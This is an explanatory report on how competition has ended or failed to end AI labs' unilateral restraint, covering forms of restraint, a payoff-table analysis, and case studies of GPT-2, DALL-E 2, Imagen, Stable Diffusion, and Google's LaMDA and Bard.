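# When AI Labs Hold Back Alone: How Competition Has Ended Their Restraint, and When It Has Not

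## What it means for an AI lab to hold back

AI labs are companies that train advanced AI models. Since 2019, several labs have withheld, delayed or limited systems that they could have built or sold, citing caution. A lab that holds back loses revenue, loses users, or gives a rival time to catch up. Its restraint is unilateral when it has no assurance that its rivals will hold back too. Some of this restraint lasted and some ended soon after a rival made a move, though the close timing is often not enough to show that the move was the cause.

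### Training a model and releasing it

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models rather than writing their rules by hand. They run an enormous body of text through a network of simple processing units, and each time the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, known as the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model with human feedback and further examples. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can work at the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time.

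Three labs matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google, whose main AI division is Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has built its own products on OpenAI's models. Meta and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have also put pressure on the leading labs, partly by publishing open weights, which anyone can download and run and no one can recall.

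A lab can withhold a finished model from the public and still benefit from using it internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the world's most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them. Some are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may use such a system to write code or help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get.

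### The forms that restraint takes

Labs have held back in at least six ways, and the same lab has often combined several.

| Form | Example | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing research | OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety | Other people's ability to copy the work |
| Withholding a model | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release for nine weeks in 2026 | Release |
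| Staged release | OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, between February and November 2019 | Release |
| Staying behind the frontier | Some people understood Anthropic, in its early years, to intend not to release a model ahead of its rivals' best | Release, and training too if the lab declines to build the model at all |
| Longer testing | OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 | Release |
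| Pause commitment | Anthropic undertook in 2023 to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell short | Training and release |

The last column's distinction between release restraint and training restraint matters. Release restraint keeps a finished model from the public or limits who may use it. Training restraint means not building a more capable model, or stopping a training run. Under the safety framework OpenAI then used, summarised in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company rated a model's dangers, after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy a model only if the rating was medium or below, but it could keep developing one rated high, so the rules required only release restraint for a high-rated model.

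Training restraint sets a lab back much more than release restraint does. A lab that withholds a finished model can release it within days if a rival forces it to, and in the meantime its researchers can use the model and its next training run can proceed. A lab that has not trained the model needs months to catch up. Release restraint alone is therefore weak evidence that a lab is slowing down. It can protect the public from misuse of a particular model while the lab's research speeds up.

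Withholding a model can even give a lab a competitive advantage. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Participants suggested that secrecy might let a lab accelerate its own research. They also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money from the models and a culture of boasting about capabilities. When a lab withholds its best model, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it is being careful or getting ahead.

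### Why holding back alone looks like a losing move

Caution takes money and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, lists its drawbacks for a company: testing, researching a system's effects, deciding not to build some products and, above all, possibly not being first to market. The first company can lock in users and get early access to scarce data, hardware and staff. If a rival is close behind, every month of extra testing puts those gains at risk.

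The result can be a collective action problem. Each lab does better by not holding back, whatever the others do, yet all would do better if all held back than if none did. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, where a higher number means a better outcome for the lab.

| Invented payoffs | Lab B holds back | Lab B pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
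| **Lab A pushes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by pushing ahead. If B pushes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pushing ahead. Either way, A gains one point by pushing ahead. The same is true for B, so both push ahead and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

In this version, A pushes ahead even if it trusts B completely. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A, and pushing ahead is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is larger for every value of *p*.

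Trust begins to matter if courts, regulators or customers punish a lab that rushes past a cautious rival, so that the 4 drops to 2. Pushing ahead is then worth *p* + 1, and A does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one half. If a lab that holds back alone also keeps some loyal customers and gets 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third. Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation from a general version of this table: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for the lab that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a cautious rival, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. They expect a close race to make cooperation harder, because a lab then has more to gain by slipping past its rival. A lab's lead is the time by which its best model is ahead of its nearest rival's, and a long lead should reduce what the lab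 loses by holding back.

The real industry differs from the table, mostly in ways that favour restraint. Being first may be worth less than labs believe, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Labs also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time. But restraint comes in degrees, and a rival cannot easily tell whether a lab is keeping its word. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that a company may sincerely intend to keep its standards but be unable to promise this credibly, because shareholders may press it to cut corners once a competitor gains ground.

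Labs have made this argument about themselves. In its system card for GPT-4 (a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards), OpenAI said it spent six months working on the model before launch partly because of the risk that racing would lower safety standards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version of Anthropic's safety framework, attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

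That claim is about the public's interest, while the payoff table covers only the labs' interests. A pause might badly hurt a lab and still make the public safer, or it might help neither. Much depends on whether the lab that pauses would otherwise have made its rivals more careful, which the table doesn't show.

Anthropic did retain two narrower promises. It promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay until its safety matches its competitors' if it has strong evidence that all those with such models can show the risk is contained. In the table's terms, Anthropic promises to hold back where it would lose little by it or where others are already cooperating, but neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival.

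Labs could agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may face challenges under competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if the fear is unfounded. Government has not set a common limit on speed either. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) observes that the accord covers safety controls and audits but not the pace of development. A lab that signed it and then slowed down would therefore still be doing so alone, and in Gan's formal model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

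### Five questions for every case

When a lab stops holding back after a rival launches something, competition may not be the reason. Readers who expect competition to end restraint can easily see that happening in every such case, so this report uses five questions to check whether it did.

1. What did the lab hold back, and what reason did it state?
2. What did the rival do?
3. What did the lab then change, and how soon?
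4. Had anyone resolved the original concern by then?
5. Does competition explain the change, or does something else?

Announcements and dates usually provide much of what is needed to answer the first three questions. The fourth requires judgement, and it distinguishes a collapse of restraint from a delay that achieved its purpose. For example, a lab might withhold a voice-cloning model because banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity. A year later a rival releases a similar model, and the lab follows within a week. If the banks have stopped relying on voices by then, the delay gave them the time they needed, and the rival's launch affected little more than the release date. But if they have changed nothing, the lab has released the model while the danger it described remains.

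A lab can also drop a concern because it was mistaken. It might learn from a year of limited use, for example, that criminals have no interest in cloned voices. Releasing the model is then a response to evidence, which the lab should be able to cite.

Restraint is harder to judge when a rival's release changes the risk itself. Once a comparable voice-cloning model is on sale, a fraudster can use that one, so withholding a second prevents less harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some companies explicitly reason this way, judging a new model by its marginal risk, which is the amount it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it leaves people exposed to the fraud, and if every lab adopts it, the least cautious lab decides for all of them. A release on these grounds still counts as a collapse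 of restraint, because competition ended the restraint and the concern remained, though it is more defensible than a release for market share.

Timing is weak evidence on the fifth question. Labs launch products so often that almost any change of course will come soon after some rival's announcement. A lab may also have changed course because it finished its safeguards, found the computing power to serve more users, or came under new management or a new law. A plan the lab wrote down before the rival's announcement is stronger evidence than an explanation it gave afterwards.

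Motives are also hard to tell apart, because caution about reputation or revenue can look exactly like caution about safety. A company whose main product depends on public trust has a commercial reason to keep an unreliable chatbot off the market. Askell and colleagues count the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation among the ordinary incentives for developing AI responsibly, so mixed motives are not disreputable. Less innocently, a company may advertise its safety commitments while cutting corners on testing, which Grey and Segerie discuss as "safety washing."

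A rival's success affects these motives differently. A company that held back for fear of embarrassment now has more to fear from being left behind, so its commercial motive favors launching quickly. The danger to users, however, is about the same as before. If the lab suddenly launches without resolving its stated concern, that suggests its caution was at least partly commercial, though a lab with a sincere worry may also give way under pressure. Whether the lab funded work on that concern during the delay or simply waited is better evidence of its motives.

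## GPT-2 and the first image generators, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI was a little-known research lab with no product to sell. It had just trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, but not reliably. OpenAI estimated that about half of GPT-2's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

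### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withhold the full model's weights, training code and data. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce and publish its results. It reasoned that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss what such models might do. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It gave no date for releasing the full model.

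In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a staged release for GPT-2, watching for harm between stages. It also shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research.

| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

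The possibility that others would copy the model shaped this schedule from the start. When OpenAI released the second model, it wrote that many others could already train something similar and that this had influenced what it judged appropriate to publish.

### Two students publish a copy

OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) that by 20 August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some were holding back deliberately. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release a large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model called Grover and kept its larger versions private. The startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, noting that the public versions of Grover and GPT-2 were the same size.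 Some groups had therefore followed OpenAI's example without a binding agreement.

A single team, at Brown University, undid this by releasing a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI security incidents, dates the replication to 22 August. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students who led the work, had no previous experience in language modelling. According to *OpenGPT-2*, the team modified Grover's code to match GPT-2's training method and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI had done. Training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. On most test datasets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

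The students argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to reproduce, and that they had just shown it wasn't. They also argued that language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. OpenAI's own work gives the second argument some support. Its detector for GPT-2 text used RoBERTa, a Facebook model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), the students' open dataset was instrumental in developing RoBERTa.

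When several groups have the same model, it will probably get out even if most of them are cautious. Suppose six groups each have an 80% chance of keeping it private for a year, and they decide independently. The chance that all six do so is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. With twenty groups, it falls to about 1%.

### Whether the copy ended OpenAI's restraint

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, eleven weeks after the Brown release. Its public statements suggest that it was following its own plan rather than giving up because someone else had moved. In August, two days before the Brown copy appeared, OpenAI had said that it planned to release the largest model in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. In November it wrote that it had kept to its staged plan even though others had released larger models since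 August.

The Brown copy therefore probably did not determine the release date. The general ease of copying did matter, because OpenAI had been taking it into account since May. But this pressure differed from the kind in the payoff table. OpenAI had no customers for the students to take. Their copy reduced the benefit of further withholding without much increasing what OpenAI would lose by it.

By November, OpenAI had spent nine months investigating its original concern with help from four research institutions, and the results were mixed. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by Cornell University, people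 gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the model released in August. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish, which meant judging the marginal risk against its own previous release. The difference between the full model and the one released in May, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large.

Detection remained unsolved. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a practical system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The difference is larger than it sounds. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be.

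When OpenAI released GPT-2, evidence had eased one of its worries, but another was still open. Its restraint had not simply collapsed. The lab had used the delay to study the danger it had described, which also counts against the suspicion that the delay was for show.

### The charge of exaggeration

That suspicion was common at the time. Jack Clark, who helped write the February announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in his newsletter *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that critics variously saw the decision as strange marketing for a trinket, an offence against academic openness, and the work of naive young people making claims about a world they did not understand. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was impressed by GPT-2's fluency but called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought. The headline also overstated OpenAI's certainty, since the company had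 said it was unsure of its decision.

The critics were largely right about the danger of GPT-2, but less so about its successors. Clark writes that all the misuses on OpenAI's list did occur, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than the team expected. Perhaps the most disruptive use was low-grade text that people published to make money, which was not on the list. Clark also concedes that OpenAI had not run enough experiments to justify each of its warnings. For example, it had tested whether readers believed synthetic news, but not whether the model could impersonate someone.

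None of this settles whether the publicity was deliberate. Announcing a powerful model while refusing to share it attracts attention whatever the motive.

Clark's more damaging criticism is that withholding the model backfired. He suspects that the slow release provoked people into building and publishing GPT-2-class models to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies. The Brown team's account fits this, since they said they made their model because the full one wasn't available. But if OpenAI had published everything in February, anyone could have had the full model six months before the Brown team's copy appeared. Backlash can shorten a delay, but the outcome is worse than with no delay only if the people it provokes go on to build things they otherwise wouldn't have.

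### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

Three years later much the same thing happened with image generators, which turn a written description into a picture, though this time money was involved. OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it on its own servers. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company first admitted 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, then added 1,000 people a week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reports that OpenAI attributed the slow opening to safety concerns.

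Google went further in May, when it announced a comparable system, Imagen, but released neither the model nor a public demonstration. Its researchers cited the risk of misuse, as well as the offensive material and social stereotypes in training data taken from the web.

Stability AI, a London startup, took the opposite course with Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with academic and other partners. ActuIA, a technology news site, described the model as similar to both DALL-E 2 and Imagen. On 10 August the company announced access for about 1,000 researchers, and on 22 August it published the weights for everyone. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) explains that anyone with a good enough graphics card could now run the model at home and use it commercially. Before the public launch, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022)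 noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures and highly toxic content.

Even Stability AI had planned to release its model in stages, but it lost control of the release. Irene Solaiman, a Hugging Face researcher who had earlier worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers. She considers restricted downloads unreliable in general, because a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass the files on.

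On 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, OpenAI removed the DALL-E 2 waiting list. It said it did so because it had learned from real-world use, made its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual, violent and other prohibited images, and built new ways to detect and stop misuse.

Neither OpenAI nor a press report from the time attributes the removal of the DALL-E waitlist to Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's stated reason does not mention competition. *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) mentions the growing number of easily available rivals, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, but that establishes only the timing.

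The earlier expansion suggests that OpenAI was already moving toward open access. On 20 July, a month before Stable Diffusion's public release, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced invitations for one million people from the waiting list. By late September, the service had more than 1.5 million users, so access was already wide when OpenAI removed the list. Still, Midjourney had opened its test version to the public in mid-July, just before those invitations. OpenAI had also begun selling image credits, at 115 for $15, which gave it a reason not to keep customers waiting while rivals were open. Competition may well have hurried the last step, but the dates don't show by how much.

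It's also unclear whether OpenAI had resolved its concern. In explaining the change, the company described better filters but gave no figures for how often they failed, so readers had to take the improvement largely on trust. OpenAI ended the limit on who could sign up in September, but it kept its other precautions. DALL-E 2 stayed on the company's servers, where OpenAI could still refuse requests and watch for abuse.

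Competition from Stable Diffusion had not ended Google's restraint by February 2023, when Solaiman still gave Google's Imagen as an example of a fully closed system. Google was not selling an image generator, so it had fewer customers to lose by waiting. That may explain why it held back, though fear for its reputation could have had the same effect.

### What open weights leave one lab able to do

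All the restrictions were still in place after an equivalent model became public. Times in the table run from each restricted model's announcement, and another model counts as equivalent if observers at the time judged it broadly similar.

| Withheld model | Time until a public equivalent | Length of the restriction | Time the restriction continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 6 months | Nearly 9 months | 2½ months |
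| DALL-E 2, waiting list | 4½ months | Nearly 6 months | 5 weeks |
| Imagen | 3 months | More than 8 months | More than 5 months |

Each lab could control public access to the capability only for roughly those first few months. Once someone publishes the weights of a similar model, a lab can't keep the capability from the public by keeping its own model private. It can still avoid adding to the harm and protect the people who use its own service. Solaiman notes that misuse of a downloadable model is hard to trace and that users can weaken or remove the model's safety controls. A filter on DALL-E 2, for example, could not stop someone from making a picture with Stable Diffusion on a home computer.

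The harm appears to have depended on how easy the models were to use as well as how capable they were. Clark writes that abuse of synthetic images rose after people built very simple interfaces, including those for Stable Diffusion. In 2019 OpenAI had asked what a sophisticated, well-funded opponent might do with GPT-2. Clark now thinks that was the wrong model of the threat, because few such organisations exist. If misuse becomes widespread only once ordinary people can manage it, delaying the first model's release by a few months protects the public only if someone uses the time to prepare for versions that are easy to use.

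How long a lab has before rivals match its model depends heavily on the cost of catching up. Clark estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 five years later, and concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper that quickly. That conclusion is too broad if it covers every model. Two students with borrowed computing power could not build a frontier system that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so GPT-2 is a limited guide to a 2026 model like Claude Mythos Preview. Falling costs eventually bring an old model within almost anyone's reach, but a lab deciding whether to wait three months needs to know how many others can afford to build a comparable model now.

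## Google's chatbot before and after ChatGPT

Google held its chatbots back for much longer than its image generator. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had been developing a similar system for years, and its executives had repeatedly refused to let the public use it freely. Less than four months later, Google released its own chatbot. ChatGPT clearly led Google to move faster, but people inside and outside the company have given different reasons for its earlier caution, and some of those reasons explain the reversal better than others.

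### Meena and LaMDA

On 28 January 2020 Google announced Meena, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that could chat about any subject. Google's researchers had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To measure how well Meena talked, they asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit almost any remark. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) reported scores of 79% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for the best of the older chatbots tested.

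Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google was not offering a public demonstration of the chatbot because it was difficult to make the model safe and unbiased. They said Google might share the trained model with researchers in the coming months, and they left factual accuracy for later work.

Meena's successor was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced it at the company's annual conference on 18 May 2021 by playing two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. In the accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, Google said its highest priority was minimising risks such as bias, hateful speech and misleading information. As with Meena, Google did not release the model to the public.

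In January 2022, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described in detail how well the system worked. Its largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. For each reply, LaMDA generated several candidates, filtered out those it scored as unsafe and ranked the rest. It could then check facts with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. In one example, LaMDA first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Joan Miró, whose career had ended before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, it replaced the claim with one about Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement, which it had found on a gallery's website.

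This checking helped, but known sources still supported only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the world. The unsupported claims may still have been true. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA remained far below human raters on both safety and factual support, and they described their work as a recipe for eventual products, not a finished product.

### The requests that Google refused

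Two of the engineers behind these models had been trying to get them released since 2020. Daniel De Freitas had started Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who joined later, had helped invent the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT also uses. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, reports that they asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant (a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users), and later to offer a public demonstration.

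Executives repeatedly turned them down, although the Assistant team ran internal experiments with LaMDA. At least once, the executives replied that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that leaders had rejected even a limited release like GPT-2's on those grounds. A Google spokesman said that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype was a long way from a product that people could safely use every day.

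The refusals came during a dispute about AI ethics inside Google. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, said that Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. It forced out her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* attributes the executives' reluctance partly to the criticism that followed. Some employees also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016.

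Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, but would not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which in 2022 launched chatbots that role-play as figures such as Socrates. Google's restraint had therefore led two of its leading engineers to leave and start a competitor a year before ChatGPT existed. Google kept LaMDA private anyway, which is some evidence that its reluctance was real, though it does not show why Google was reluctant.

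### Lemoine and the AI Test Kitchen

By 2022 Google was moving closer to a release. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested LaMDA, said that Google considered launching a version at its May 2022 conference but decided against it because his conclusion that the model was sentient was causing controversy inside the company.

Lemoine published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, and Google put him on leave in early June (Prater, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, 2022). The company dismissed him on 22 July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had broken its employment and data security rules (Dawn, *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, 2022). Several AI researchers also rejected his claims. One of them, Gary Marcus, called the claims "nonsense on stilts" (Engadget, *Google fires researcher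 who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*).

Lemoine was in dispute with Google, so his account of a shelved release calls for some caution. But Kelly reports on the technology site ITPro that Mustafa Suleyman, who later ran Microsoft's AI division, has also claimed that Google nearly launched a chatbot before OpenAI did.

Google did release a much smaller product, an app called AI Test Kitchen. It previewed the app in May 2022 and began admitting small groups of users in the United States on 25 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* describes three guided demonstrations. Users could name a place and imagine exploring it, have LaMDA break a goal into a list of smaller tasks, or have a conversation about dogs.

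This staged release limited the subjects users could discuss as well as the number of users. Google had some reason for such tight limits. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* reports that testers Google recruited to attack the model before the opening had found further harmful outputs that were easy to miss. When Google (2022) invited New Zealanders to register for the app in October, it wrote of "a great responsibility to get this right."

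### The code red

Until then, OpenAI's progress had not pushed Google into a broad release. In November 2022 a reporter asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice-president for research, about the excitement over DALL-E. He called it "a little bit annoying," since Google had developed much of the underlying technology, but added that Google was not chasing likes and clicks (MarketBeat, 2023).

ChatGPT was harder to dismiss because it answered questions in plain sentences, which made it look like a possible substitute for Google's search engine. At a Google staff meeting in the week of 5 December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it already had LaMDA. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes at length from CNBC's report of the answers. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI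 division, said that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would do Google more harm, because people had to be able to trust its answers. Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving more conservatively.

Dean also said that the technology was not ready for a broad rollout. He thought factual errors mattered most in search-like uses, while bias, toxicity and safety mattered in others. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* took this to mean that LaMDA would mostly stay in the background until Google could rely on it. But Dean told staff that Google wanted to move such models into real products, and Pichai promised a lot for 2023.

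Within two weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red," its term for a company-wide emergency, *The New York Times* reported on 21 December. The reporters, Grant and Metz, had obtained an internal memo and an audio recording. They wrote that Pichai had disrupted the work of many groups and that Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build and launch AI products before its conference in May. The reassigned staff therefore included people whose job had been to find problems.

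A month later the *Times* reported, in an article that Khaleej Times republished, that Pichai had brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into the discussions. They had left their daily roles in 2019. In several December meetings, they reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put chatbot features into search. Google now planned to unveil more than 20 products and a version of its search engine with a chatbot in 2023.

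| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 0 |
| Week of 5 December 2022 | Pichai and Dean defend Google's caution to staff | 5 to 9 |
| 21 December 2022 | The press reports the code red | 21 |
| 20 January 2023 | The press reports the founders' return and faster reviews | 51 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 68 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public, with a waiting list | 111 |

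Google did not publish the date of the code red, so 21 days is an upper limit. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) covered the news the day it appeared.

### A faster path through review

The code red also changed how Google decided whether a product was ready. According to an internal slide presentation that the *Times* reviewed, Google set up a "Green Lane" for new AI products and pressed the employees who checked technology for fairness and ethical problems to approve these products faster. The company would also help development teams conduct their own reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted.

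According to the presentation, Google's priorities for the planned search chatbot were accurate facts, safety and the removal of misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading content rather than prevent it. Google named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. In a separate analysis, it found that its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content performed worse than OpenAI's, based on figures OpenAI had published.

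In one example of this recalibration, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group at a December meeting that products could score lower in some of the categories Google assesses before release. She said child safety still required 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports her remarks.

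Google had no strict system for reviewing products before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, some of Google Cloud's business and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Before the code red, executives had kept LaMDA private by refusing individual requests, so they could reverse their position without breaking any published rule. Google changed its published rules later, in 2025.

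Google's public message remained cautious. In the month of the code red, its senior vice-president for technology and society, James Manyika, told a San Francisco conference that AI carried an extraordinary range of risks (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). The company told the *Times* that it was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

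### Bard

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that used LaMDA's technology and information from the web. It opened Bard to selected testers first and promised a wider release within weeks. Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know he had made Google dance.

Google came close to admitting that competition had changed its standards. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that it often reconsidered its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it was not perfect because there was so much excitement.

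Fortune (2023) reports that Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its first public demonstration, a promotional video, and that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. Bing's demonstration contained errors too, but Google had built its business on reliable answers. The fall in the share price doesn't measure the effect of the error alone, since investors were also worried that Microsoft's chatbot would take users from Google. Still, the error was roughly the sort of embarrassment that Dean had warned about two months earlier.

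In an email to staff that month, Pichai wrote that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market and had earned users' trust over time. His argument has held up fairly well. Google's Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, according to *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), and OpenAI then declared a code red of its own (Goldman, 2025). In early 2023, however, Google was acting as if it had little time.

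At a staff meeting on 2 March, executives told employees that Bard was a companion and not a search engine, but one conceded that Google could not stop people from using it like search. Dean had said that factual errors were a particular danger in search-like products. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people who signed up, calling it an experiment.

### The warnings from staff

Bloomberg published its investigation in April, after interviewing 18 current and former employees and reviewing internal documents. It found that Google had asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar." Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message in February that called Bard "worse than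 useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

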